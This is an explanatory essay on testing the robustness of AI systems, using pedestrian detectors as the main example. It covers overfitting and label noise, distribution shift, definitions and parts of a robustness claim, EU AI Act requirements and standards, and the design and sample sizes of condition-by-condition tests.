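# Testing AI robustness across conditions, and how overfitting makes models overreact to small input changes

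## How a model learns from data, and what can differ when it is used

A machine learning model is a function from inputs, such as a photograph, a row of figures or a sentence, to outputs, such as a category, a number or more text. Programmers choose the general form of the function but leave many of its numbers, called parameters, unset. A training procedure then adjusts the parameters until the outputs agree well with a collection of examples. The trained model can work very well on cases that resemble those examples and much worse when conditions change, sometimes even when the change is too slight for a person to notice. Roughly speaking, a system is robust if its performance holds up under such changes. One common explanation of why models often aren't robust is overfitting, in which the function follows accidental details of the training examples too closely.

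A camera system that detects pedestrians from a moving car takes an image as input. An image of 768 by 768 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, consists of about 1.8 million numbers. The system outputs a list of boxes, each with a class such as "person" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Testers compare these boxes with boxes that people have drawn by hand. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the usual rule that a pedestrian counts as found if the area shared by the system's box and the hand-drawn box is more than half of the total area they cover. The miss rate is the proportion of pedestrians for whom no box passes this test.

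### Training and labels

In supervised learning, every example pairs an input x with a label y, the correct answer for that input. The model's output is f(x, θ), where θ stands for all the model's parameters. A loss function turns the difference between f(x, θ) and y into a single number, which is larger when the output is worse. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives two common choices, the squared difference for numerical outputs and the cross-entropy for categories. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct category. If a person is present, a detector that gives "person" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, while one that gives it a probability of 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3. Training computes the loss on a batch of examples, works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower that loss, moves every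 parameter a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process with the next batch. One pass through all the examples is an epoch.

This procedure does not check whether the labels are right. Label errors, known as label noise, are common in pedestrian data. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, had annotators recheck the pedestrians in KITTI, a standard collection of street images, and found at least 18% of the pedestrian labels missing or inaccurate. Much of the same team then re-annotated four well-known datasets for *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026). They found that wrong classes were rare, at most 2.6% of the original labels, and that most errors were missing boxes around small or half-hidden objects. The number of errors depends heavily on which objects one thinks should be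 labelled. Across all classes in KITTI, missing boxes came to 57.4% of the original labels when every visible object counted, but to 2.4% when the count included only objects at least 40 pixels high, on which annotators largely agreed. On the stricter count, misplaced boxes outnumbered missing ones in three of the four datasets.

A missing box does harm because training treats the pixels of a real pedestrian as background, so the loss goes up whenever the detector finds that person.

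### Held-out data

A low loss on the training examples is little evidence that a model will do well on new ones, since a model with enough parameters could in effect store the answers. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training, called held-out data, and measure performance on those. They usually split the held-out data into a validation set for comparing versions of the model and a test set for the final figure. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) recommends reserving about a tenth of the data for the test set and using it only once, at the very end. If developers instead use test scores to pick the best of twenty models, the choice depends partly on luck and the winning score is too high.

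A held-out score estimates the error to expect on new cases from the same source. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) defines the generalisation gap as |R(f) − R̂(f)|, where R̂(f) is the average loss on the training examples and R(f) is the average loss over the whole population they came from. Nobody can compute R(f) directly, so the held-out error is used as an estimate. This estimate is reliable only if the held-out examples are drawn fairly from that population.

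Success on new data of the same kind as the training data gives no guidance about data of another kind, as Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024) point out in *Machine Learning Robustness*. For example, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime street images containing 16,784 labelled people. They scored each class by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed objects and false alarms. One of the five, YOLO11m, scored 0.64 for people on held-out images from clear days and 0.42 on night images. Its clear-day score, though a fair estimate for clear days, was far too high as an estimate for night.

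Held-out scores are still somewhat useful for predicting performance in other conditions, because models that do better on familiar data tend to do better on unfamiliar data too. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes this correlation as typical but not dependable. In its tests, which changed how labels were distributed across data sources, scores on the changed data varied widely between training runs and did not correlate with scores on familiar data.

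### Overfitting

Overfitting means fitting accidental details of the training examples that do not carry over to new cases. *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) writes each label as y = T(x) + ξ, where T is the true relation between input and output and ξ is noise specific to that example. A good model approximates T, while an overfitted one also reproduces some of the training noise, which does not help with new examples because their noise will be different. The opposite fault, underfitting, occurs when the model is too simple or trained too briefly to capture T.

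Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, produced the effect on purpose. They took MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, replaced a fixed share of the training labels with wrong digits, and trained a small neural network for 200 epochs. They did this ten times for each share, and the table gives the averages. Training error is measured against the labels as supplied, including the wrong ones, and held-out error is measured against the true digits.

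| Wrong labels in the training set | Stage of training | Training error | Held-out error | Wrong labels reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | about epoch 5 | 21.0% | 2.7% | 3% or less |
| 20% | epoch 200 | 0.8% | 14.5% | 97.9% |
| 40% | about epoch 5 | 40.9% | 3.5% | 3% or less |
| 40% | epoch 200 | 1.3% | 34.1% | 98.0% |

With 20% of its training labels wrong, the network performed best around epoch 5, although its training error was still high. It gave the true digit for 96% of the mislabelled images, and each of those correct answers counted as a training error. (The early held-out figures are slightly optimistic because they come from whichever epoch scored best on the test images.) The network then began to memorise, that is, to reproduce the answers to particular examples without using a general rule. The share of wrong labels it reproduced passed 10% at epoch 11 and 90% at epoch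 44. Training error kept falling, but held-out error ended more than five times as high as its minimum.

When all the labels were correct, the same network reached a training error of practically zero and a held-out error of 1.5%, against 1.4% at its best. A very close fit therefore did little harm when there was no label noise to fit. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) uses the term benign overfitting for models that fit their training data perfectly and still predict new data well. These numbers may not carry over to images of pedestrians, because Baygorrea and Gomes placed their label errors at random. Label errors in street images cluster on small and hidden objects, and a model could learn that pattern as if it were a rule.

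A gap between training error and held-out error is a symptom of overfitting, but it does not by itself show that the model responds strongly to small changes in its input. The gap compares average errors on two sets of unaltered cases. Suppose that the few people in yellow coats in a training set all happen to have no box drawn around them, and the detector learns to give yellow coats a low score. It will miss such people on new streets, and its held-out error will rise. Yet adding faint noise to an image of a yellow coat may leave the score just as low. Conversely, a detector with hardly any gap may stop detecting a pedestrian after a tiny change of a kind not found in the held-out images.

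Textbooks associate overfitting with high variance, which is easy to confuse with sensitivity to input changes. Variance is how much the output for a fixed input differs between models trained on different samples of data. Sensitivity is how much the output of a fixed model differs when the input changes. There are reasons to expect a link between the two, but the link has to be justified, and a held-out score does not justify it.

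### What can differ in use

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) divides it into three forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained only on daytime images and used at night. In label shift, some answers become more or less frequent, as when a car leaves a motorway for a shopping street, where pedestrians are common. In concept shift, the correct answer for a given input changes. The KITTI dataset labels seated people as a separate class, so a detector that follows its labels will be wrong wherever the rules count a person on a bench as a pedestrian.

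Sorting the changes by cause is more useful for testing. Natural conditions such as weather, light and equipment are the most familiar. The five detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested scored 9 to 13% lower on people in fog than on clear days, 21 to 27% lower in rain and 35 to 49% lower at night. But the clear images came from one dataset and the rest from another, so other differences between the datasets also affect these figures. The results for buses suggest that this matters. All five detectors scored higher on buses in fog than in clear weather, which fog can hardly explain, and the foggy images contained only 23 buses.

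The effect of a new camera is easier to isolate, because a simulator can keep everything else the same. In *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) recorded simulated drives through two sets of cameras at once, so the streets, traffic and weather were identical. One set was placed as on a sport utility vehicle, and the other was 50 cm lower and closer together, as on a small car. Detectors trained on images from one set lost accuracy on images from the other.

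Other changes are far smaller. An image sensor adds a little random noise to every picture, especially in poor light. This makes each pixel value slightly too high or too low, but the picture looks the same to a person. An adversarial perturbation may be just as faint, but an attacker has chosen it to do the most damage to the output. The effects of random errors in a million pixels largely cancel out, whereas an attacker can choose every pixel's change to lower the pedestrian's score. Ben Braiek and Khomh mention invisible noise that leads a medical model to classify harmless moles as malignant. They also count visible alterations as adversarial, such as sunglasses on a face that a detector is supposed to find, so adversarial changes are often small but don't have to be.

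For systems that take text, the corresponding change is rewording. Some newer detectors accept a written description of what to look for, and an operator might type "pedestrians" one day and "people on foot" the next. Both descriptions request the same thing, so the detector should draw the same boxes, but the change in wording may change its output. Language models routinely receive this kind of variation because people phrase the same question differently.

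Finally, the mix of cases can change even if no single case looks unusual. Li and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on four sets of street images and found that, on average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. Children made up only about 3% of the pedestrians whose age the researchers labelled, so the overall miss rate of a little over 24% almost entirely reflects how often the detectors missed adults. Outside a school, where half of the pedestrians might be children, the same detectors would miss about 34% of pedestrians if their miss rates for children and adults stayed the same.

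Children are scarce in the data, but Li and colleagues point to their size as a likely reason detectors miss them, because children fill fewer pixels and detectors generally miss small objects more often. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) found detectors biased against pedestrians seen from the side, who are often the ones crossing the road, and against people with straight elbows. Side views are a minority in their dataset, but people with straight elbows make up three quarters of it. Rarity therefore can't fully explain these biases, unless the detectors' own training images had a very different mix.

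We can't tell what caused any of these failures from the failure alone. YOLO11m lost about a third of its score for people at night, but its training set contained no night images. A detector that had learned everything general about pedestrians in daylight, with no overfitting at all, might have done equally badly. We therefore have to ask separately whether a system's performance holds when conditions change and, if it doesn't, whether overfitting is the reason.

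## What it means for an AI system to be robust

In 2021, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a technical report on neural networks. It defines a robust system as one that can "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". The report deals mainly with changes in the input data, but according to a note, the definition also covers hardware failure and other circumstances.

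Read literally, the definition fits no system. If mud covers a car's camera, the image contains no information about the pedestrian ahead, so no detector can find her. The word "any" also makes the claim impossible to verify by testing. Each of the 1.8 million numbers in a street image usually has 256 possible values, so the number of possible images has more than four million digits. No feasible number of successful tests can establish a claim about all of them, though one failure would refute it. A mathematical proof can cover many inputs at once, but only within a region defined beforehand. ISO/IEC acknowledges that existing methods don't assess robustness as a whole and give only partial indicators of it.

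ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3* (2025), a draft for a later part of the series, uses the same wording, but as a general goal supported by several properties. Anyone who tests a system under the draft in effect replaces "any circumstances" with a list of particular ones, because they must write down the intended domain of use and the kind of unusual condition in question, and must usually set a threshold in advance.

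### The four parts of a robustness claim

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, work out what such a list has to contain. They define robustness as the relative stability of a target under interventions on a modifier. The target is whatever must stay stable, and the modifier is whatever changes. A complete claim also states the domain, which is the range of changes it covers, and the tolerance, which is how far the target may move. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, take a similar view and organise it around "robustness of what" and "robustness to what", with thresholds that depend on the use. For a pedestrian detector, a complete claim might look like this (the figures are invented):

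| Part | Question | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What must stay stable? | The miss rate for pedestrians at least 40 pixels high, at a fixed rate of false alarms |
| Modifier | What changes? | The amount of light |
| Domain | Over what range? | From midday sun to a street at night with working lamps |
| Tolerance | How much movement is acceptable? | The miss rate rises by at most 5 percentage points and never exceeds 15% |

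The choice of target determines which failures count. Tamponi and colleagues compare a video filter for children, which should block some harmless videos rather than let a harmful one through, with a shoplifting detector, whose owner may accept false alerts to catch most thieves. A pedestrian detector has to balance missing people against braking for shadows. If the robustness claim did not fix the false alarm rate, the detector could keep its miss rate low at night by reporting people everywhere.

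Freiesleben and Grote treat robustness as a causal notion. A robustness claim is about what would happen to the target if someone changed the modifier, so a fair test changes only the modifier, such as the light, and keeps everything else the same. Comparing clear images from one dataset with foggy images from another, as Mahin and colleagues did, does not meet this standard. The modifier can also be a change to the model itself. For example, a manufacturer may round a model's parameters to fewer digits so that it runs on a cheaper chip, and the ISO/IEC draft recommends checking robustness again after such a step. Using the system can also cause the change. Freiesleben and Grote describe a lending model that was fair at first but after a few months charged marginalised groups higher interest, because more privileged applicants had learned how to game it.

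The domain of a claim can be narrower or wider than the operating domain, the range of conditions under which the system is meant to work. The ISO/IEC draft gives the example of a speech recogniser for German as people speak it in Germany. Its operating domain includes background voices, cheap microphones and rare technical words. Austrian German lies outside it, and testing the system on Austrian speakers does not guarantee that it will work for them, but the results help users know what to expect. The draft also treats a changed mix of cases as a robustness concern, such as when 80% of speakers are men but the system was built for equal numbers of men and women. By that standard, the pedestrian detectors that would miss more people outside a school have a robustness problem, even though no individual pedestrian has become harder to detect.

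How much tolerance to allow depends on how much harm a failure would do. Freiesleben and Grote would allow much less for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that spots emails from fraudulent academic publishers. This choice alone can decide whether a system counts as robust. Mahin and colleagues tested five detectors whose performance at detecting people fell 9 to 13% in fog. If the tolerance is a 10% loss, only some of them are robust to fog. If it is 15%, all five are, although all five still fail in rain and at night.

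### How robustness differs from related properties

In December 2025, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published a guide to robustness for companies. According to the guide, one purpose of robustness is to maintain the accuracy measured during development throughout the system's life, especially on inputs that belong to the system's domain but were not in the development data. Robustness therefore concerns what happens to the level of accuracy after development. Several other terms are close in meaning to accuracy and robustness, and people often use them interchangeably.

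| Property | What it describes | Pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the output is right under stated conditions | It finds 90% of pedestrians on clear days |
| Robustness | How well performance holds when conditions change | It still finds 87% at night |
| Reliability | Whether the system goes on performing as specified over time | It does as well in its third year as in its first |
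| Run-to-run consistency | Whether the same input gives the same output each time | Two passes over one image give the same boxes |
| Stability | Whether the output stays the same under a stated change | Faint noise leaves every box where it was |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes for a given input change | A slightly darker image lowers a confidence score from 0.9 to 0.7 |
| Resilience | Whether the system keeps working, or recovers, after a fault | One camera fails and a second takes over |

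Sources distinguish these terms differently. AESIA, following another ISO/IEC standard, notes that robustness is often considered one component of reliability. It defines stability and sensitivity in almost the same way, as limits on how much the output may change when the input does. The ISO/IEC draft separates them more clearly. Under its definitions, a stable system's output stays unchanged, while a sensitivity requirement lets the output change within set bounds. In the table and from here on, sensitivity is a quantity to measure, and a high value can be good or bad.

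Run-to-run consistency is the baseline for every other comparison. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. If a model changes its answer to 6% of questions when nobody has altered anything, and to 8% after a rewording, the rewording accounts for only about two percentage points. Work on AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, measures this kind of consistency separately.

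### Local and global robustness

Most robustness tests start from one input and check how the model handles similar ones. AESIA gives the example of a classifier that correctly labels an image as a car. A local robustness requirement might be that the classifier gives the same label when the image is rotated by 5 degrees. Meeting this requirement for one image doesn't show that the classifier would meet it for others.

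AESIA also describes a system that flags complaints as probably false, where the most serious error is to dismiss a true one. The developers select equal numbers of true and false complaints, replace 5% of the words in each with random words from a general Spanish vocabulary, and study how the outputs change. The test is easy to run and can reveal whether single keywords trigger the verdict. But it is sound only if the replacements don't change the correct answer. A random replacement can remove the word "not" or replace "knife" with "spoon", in which case a changed output may be correct.

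Global robustness is a guarantee over every input in a specified range. AESIA advises providers of high-risk systems to check both local and global robustness. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) identifies a problem with the obvious way to define global robustness exactly. Given a measure of distance between inputs and a margin ε greater than zero, a behaviour, such as reporting a pedestrian, is locally robust at input s if the system shows it at every realistic input closer to s than ε. The behaviour is globally robust if it is locally robust wherever the system shows it. Hornischer proves that if any realistic input can be changed continuously into any other while passing only through realistic inputs, the only globally robust behaviours are those the system shows always or never.

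For example, a street camera's detector might report a pedestrian standing in clear view. Fog then slowly thickens until she is invisible, she walks away, and the fog lifts from an empty street. Every image along the way is realistic, and we can choose a sequence of them in which each image differs from the next by less than ε. If the detector is globally robust, it must also report a pedestrian in the second image, which is within the margin of the first. The same holds for each later image, so the detector must report a pedestrian in the last one, even though the street is empty.

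A detector that tells occupied streets from empty ones must therefore change its output somewhere, and images close to that point can't all have the full margin. Hornischer considers two ways to relax the requirement. Letting the margin vary between inputs makes the guarantee too weak, because some margins could be tiny. He finds a probabilistic requirement more promising. A detector that stops detecting a clearly visible person after a faint change is still at fault, because its output doesn't have to change there. Ideally, it would change in thick fog, where people also hesitate.

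### Cases that test the definition

In practice, a robustness claim needs a minimum level of performance as well as a limit on how far performance can drop. The 15% ceiling in the example above sets that minimum. Without one, a detector that reports no pedestrians in any image would count as robust, because its output is the same in sun, rain and darkness, and its performance can't drop when it already misses every pedestrian. Tamponi and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a trained system whose performance under standard conditions is already established. Freiesleben and Grote likewise hold that robustness presupposes a model that generalises under training conditions.

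The retention ratio, a popular summary figure, has the same weakness. It divides performance under changed conditions by performance under normal conditions. Suppose model A gets 90% of cases right normally and 81% under changed conditions, while model B goes from 50% to 49%. The ratio is 0.90 for A and 0.98 for B, so B looks more robust, even though A is still right far more often under the changed conditions. Subtracting instead of dividing gives the same ranking, since A drops nine points and B drops one. Comparing error rates makes A look even worse, because its error rate nearly doubles from 10% to 19%, while B's rises only from 50% to 51%.

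The ISO/IEC draft's method based on performance drops has this flaw. It treats a smaller drop as greater robustness and passes a system whose drop is below the threshold. The draft describes robustness as building on existing performance, but its pass rule sets no minimum performance. Retention ratios are most useful for comparing models that start from similar levels, and even then the two underlying scores should appear beside them. A ratio above 1, which the detectors in the previous section would get for buses in fog, suggests that the two sets of test cases differ in more than the condition of interest.

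Some systems fail if their output doesn't change with the input. AESIA mentions an AI-controlled insulin pump whose doses must stay within the manufacturer's recommended limits. Suppose a patient's correct dose rises by one unit for every 50 milligrams per decilitre of blood glucose. When glucose goes from 150 to 200, a pump that keeps the dose constant gives one unit too little, and a pump that adds five units gives four too many. A sensor error of one or two milligrams per decilitre should barely affect the dose. Dose limits rule out dangerous extremes, but a pump could stay within them without adjusting the dose to the patient's glucose at all.

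As before, T(x) is the correct output and f(x) is the system's output. When the input changes from x to x′, robustness requires f(x′) to stay close to T(x′), not necessarily to f(x). For faint noise in a street image, these two requirements are nearly the same, because the noise doesn't move any pedestrians and so the correct boxes don't change. For the pump, they differ. The ISO/IEC draft includes a milder case, a system that rates how positive a text is. If a tester adds a cheerful phrase at the end, the system's confidence that the text is positive should rise, or at least not fall by more than a set amount.

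A system can also respond to difficult conditions by safely stopping or handing over control. A driverless shuttle that detects thick fog and pulls over avoids collisions, but it no longer carries passengers. It is robust to fog if the target is safety, but not if the target is availability. The ISO/IEC draft accepts handing control to an operator as a way to achieve robustness. The test then has to check whether the system recognises the conditions that should trigger the handover. Availability also needs its own tolerance, because a shuttle that pulled over needlessly would still meet the safety requirement.

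### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to be robust. Article 15, reprinted in AESIA's guide, says these systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. Permitted means include backup systems and fail-safe plans. A recital, an explanatory passage before the articles, mentions mechanisms that safely interrupt a system's operation when it goes outside set limits, so the shuttle's behaviour in fog could well count as compliance.

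Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. It requires systems to resist outsiders' attempts to exploit their vulnerabilities, including through adversarial inputs.

The Article is fairly informative about the changes a system must withstand, but it gives very little detail on the other three parts of a robustness claim. It doesn't specify which kind of performance has to hold, and the domain depends on each system's intended purpose. For the tolerance, it gives only the phrases "appropriate" and "as resilient as possible". As Tamponi and colleagues point out, the provisions contain no metrics or acceptability thresholds, and the Act leaves it to the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

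Technical standards are supposed to fill the gap. If a system complies with a harmonised standard that the European Commission has reviewed and listed in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that the system meets the corresponding requirements, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for such standards on subjects including robustness. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set a new goal of the fourth quarter of 2026. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had come out, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service regularly updates.

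The standard on robustness is now further off. In May 2025, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body, listed accuracy and robustness as the subject of draft standard prEN 18229-2, and AESIA still described the draft that way in December. By July 2026, Luxembourg's standards portal, in Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), listed the same number under the title "Transparency". A newer DIN page combines the old title with a summary about transparency, which is likely to confuse readers. DIN now has separate projects for accuracy (Part 4) and robustness (Part 5, prEN 18229-5), both with a starting date of 4 August 2026.

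The deadlines for the high-risk duties have also moved. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before most of those duties were due to apply. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products such as medical devices. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* emphasises that these dates hold whether or not the standards are ready, because legislators dropped an earlier plan to link the two. The drafters of the robustness standard therefore have about sixteen months between the start of their project and the first deadline, and the Commission must complete its review in the same period for providers to benefit in time.

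### General or sector-specific standards

StandICT.eu, an EU initiative that supports standards experts, describes the companion standard on accuracy as "not specific to any particular sector" in its *AI trustworthiness framework*. Tamponi and colleagues argue that this approach suits robustness badly. They compare two studies that used neural networks to detect disease in images. One studied kidney cancer in tissue samples and tested resistance to six kinds of adversarial attack at three strengths each. The other looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, training on Chinese images and testing on American ones. Both measured the same quantity before and after the change, but neither test could have replaced the other. They argue that a standard general enough to cover both lets providers choose whichever test they expect to pass.

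The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, prefers a few general requirements, with sector-specific provisions only where strictly necessary. Tamponi and colleagues grant that general standards are more efficient to develop and maintain. The delays strengthen that case, since bodies that have struggled to finish one general set would hardly have produced a separate one for every sector by 2027. Common terms also help providers whose systems serve several sectors. But the Joint Research Centre also expects its general requirements to be prescriptive and clear enough for specific uses, which Tamponi and colleagues doubt a single general document can achieve. They also note that the Commission's own request calls for domain-specific specifications where relevant and for at least a range of technical options.

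They propose a layered compromise. General standards would fix the principles and vocabulary, and documents for each domain would list the changes that matter there. A shared repository would collect tests and benchmarks and allow updates between revisions. The proposal relies heavily on the repository because their own comparison suggests that a standard for a whole sector could still be too broad, since both disease detectors belong to healthcare, and even to medical imaging.

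A general standard can require every provider to state all four parts of a robustness claim and justify them before testing, much as the ISO/IEC draft does. It can't specify how many missed pedestrians or missed tumours are too many. Under the ISO/IEC draft, each organisation sets its own threshold, so it could choose an undemanding one, record a plausible reason, and still follow the procedure. Sector-specific rules would be most useful for setting that limit, since it depends on how much harm a failure does and what the alternatives are.

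## Testing performance across environmental conditions

To test a robustness claim, developers have to choose specific images, count the errors and decide whether the claim holds. The example claim in the previous section allowed the detector's miss rate to rise by at most 5 percentage points as the light changed, and never above 15%. On a real street, it also rains, the lens gets dirty, next year's car may carry a different camera, and several of these things can happen at once. The table sets out a common way to organise the work and compares it with the six steps in AESIA's guide.

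| Step | For the pedestrian detector | In AESIA's guide |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the operating domain | Town streets, from midday to lamp-lit night, in any common weather | No separate step |
| 2. List the factors and their levels | Light, weather, lens, camera | Step 2, plan the experiments |
| 3. Choose metrics and tolerances | Miss rate at a fixed false alarm rate, with the limits above | Step 1, set requirements and metrics |
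| 4. Measure a baseline | Midday, clear weather, clean lens | No separate step |
| 5. Vary the conditions | Run the detector in each chosen combination | Step 3, run the experiments |
| 6. Analyse by condition | One miss rate for each combination | Step 4, analyse the results |
| 7. Decide | Compare every miss rate with the limits | Steps 5 and 6, interpret and decide |
| 8. Repeat | Test again after a failure or a change | Step 6, return to an earlier stage |

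Testing starts with defining the operating domain, because the domain determines what counts as a failure. A detector that misses people in a snowstorm has a serious defect if it is used in cars sold in Norway, but perhaps none if it is used only in trucks inside a warehouse. In *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) distinguish verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks whether it solves the user's problem. If the specified domain leaves out snow, the detector can pass verification but fail validation for drivers in Norway.

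The draft standard from ISO/IEC (2025) describes two ways to find the environmental factors to test. In the top-down method, testers divide the domain into parts, such as weather, lighting and road conditions, and derive specific disturbances from each. In the bottom-up method, they collect failures from the field and look for kinds of disturbance that nobody had listed. The draft recommends the top-down method at the start of a project, when there are usually no field failures to learn from.

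A team has to set its metrics and tolerances before it sees the results, because after measuring a miss rate of 14%, it will easily persuade itself that 15% was always a sensible limit. Under the ISO/IEC draft, a team that can't set its thresholds at the outset must set them during design, using a measurement of baseline performance.

AESIA's steps follow much the same order, but they separate analysis from interpretation. Interpretation means looking at all the experiments together and over time, which can show that a small loss, acceptable alone, is part of a steady decline across versions. The guide illustrates the steps with a system that recommends employees for promotion. Its provider picks four properties to test (reliability, stability, sensitivity and relevance, meaning how much each input affects the output) and sets a threshold and builds a separate held-out dataset for each. It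 also keeps a control group, which partly serves as a baseline. Because no suitable mathematical proof method exists for the system, the provider uses statistical and empirical tests.

In the guide's last step, a provider whose system is not robust enough adds objectives, metrics or "other measures", rethinks the experiments, changes how it collects data or corrects the analysis, and repeats this until it reaches the goal. This step needs some care because nearly all of these changes alter the test rather than the system, which could eventually pass by luck. Suppose a detector is slightly outside its tolerance and has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck. Over ten independent attempts, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Using a fresh set of images for the final decision reduces this risk. Keeping a record of failed attempts also helps, and the provider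 in AESIA's example stores every round of experiments with the model version tested.

### Choosing which combinations to test

Suppose the testers choose three light levels (midday, dusk and night), four kinds of weather (clear, rain, fog and snow), two lens states (clean and dirty) and two cameras (A and B). That gives 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations. With 1,000 labelled pedestrians for each combination, the full set would need 48,000, many of them in conditions as rare as snow at dusk.

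Pairwise testing, a method from software engineering, reduces the number of tests. It requires only that every level of each factor appear at least once with every level of every other factor. There are 44 such pairs of levels here, and each test covers six. At least 12 tests are needed, because light and weather alone form 12 pairs and each test can cover only one of them. The plan below covers all 44 pairs in 12 tests. Each cell gives the lens state and the camera.

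| | Clear | Rain | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midday | clean, A | dirty, B | clean, B | dirty, A |
| Dusk | dirty, B | clean, A | dirty, A | clean, B |
| Night | clean, B | dirty, A | clean, A | dirty, B |

Every row and every column contains both lens states and both cameras, and all four pairings of lens and camera occur somewhere.

A pairwise plan can miss failures that occur only when three factors combine. This one covers 12 of the 24 combinations of light, weather and lens, and it tests fog at night only with a clean lens. If oncoming headlights scatter in the fog and again in the dirt on the lens, the detector might fail only at night, in fog, with a dirty lens, and the 12 tests would not reveal it.

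It also makes causes hard to identify. If the detector does badly at dusk in clear weather, the cause could be the light, the dirty lens or camera B. The ISO/IEC draft therefore requires testers to assess each disturbance separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations. Here, separate assessment requires a baseline and seven tests that each change one factor: two other light levels, three other kinds of weather, a dirty lens and a second camera. Only the baseline is already in the table, so the two plans together need 19 conditions. Adding a test for fog at night with a dirty lens brings the total to 20, less than half of 48. Choosing that extra test requires knowledge of optics, because a counting rule alone can't identify it.

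### Averages and sample sizes

Developers often summarise a test with one average over all images. Suppose a test set is 95% clear images and 5% foggy ones, and a system that decides whether a street image contains a pedestrian is right on 97% of the clear images and 60% of the foggy ones. Its average accuracy is 0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 60%, or a little over 95%. A reader who sees only that average probably wouldn't guess that the system gets 40% of foggy images wrong. Foggy images account for about 41% of the errors. Even if the system failed on every foggy image, its average would still be about 92%.

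Testers should report a figure for each condition, such as a miss rate or a retention ratio, and highlight the worst. For the detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested, an average over all the images would have depended mainly on how many night images the dataset contained.

When a model is tested in many conditions, its worst result is partly bad luck. If a detector truly misses 10% of pedestrians in all 20 conditions, and the testers use 300 pedestrians for each, chance alone would typically push the highest measured miss rate to about 13%. The testers should test that condition again on new images before blaming it.

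The number of test runs needed in each condition depends on how low a failure rate the testers want to claim. Suppose a driverless shuttle must stop for a pedestrian and succeeds in all 300 independent runs. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of that record is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% for p = 1%. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but not that it is close to zero. In general, n runs without failure give an upper bound of roughly 3/n, so a bound of one failure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without failure. The bound applies to each condition separately. If the testers cover 20 conditions and want all 20 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, a standard correction raises the requirement from about 300 runs without failure per condition to about 600.

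The runs also have to be independent. A camera recording 30 frames per second produces 300 frames in ten seconds, and they may all show the same woman crossing the same road. If the detector detects her in the first frame, it will probably detect her in most of the others, so the 300 frames provide little more evidence than a single run.

Most pedestrian detectors miss some people, so a test has to show whether the miss rate stays within its limits. Suppose a detector may miss at most 15% of people in fog, and its miss rate may rise at most 5 percentage points above the baseline. If it misses 12% of 300 people in fog, the margin of error is about 3.7 points either way, so the true rate could be above 15%. With 1,000 people, the margin shrinks to about 2 points, which is enough to show that the detector meets the 15% limit. But if the baseline miss rate is 8%, also measured on 1,000 people,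 the rise is 4 points with a margin of about 2.6, so the true rise could still exceed 5 points. Testing the same scenes with and without fog usually narrows this margin, because differences between the pedestrians no longer add to the uncertainty.

For very rare failures, the ISO/IEC draft describes methods from reliability engineering that estimate the probability of a failure and compare it with a critical probability set beforehand. In one of them, multi-level splitting, testers generate many random disturbances, keep those that bring the detector closest to failing, generate variations of these, and repeat. If about one case in ten gets through each of three rounds, the estimated failure rate is 1 in 1,000, and each round needs perhaps a few hundred samples. This works only if a computer can generate the disturbances, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on the assumptions about how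 often each disturbance occurs.

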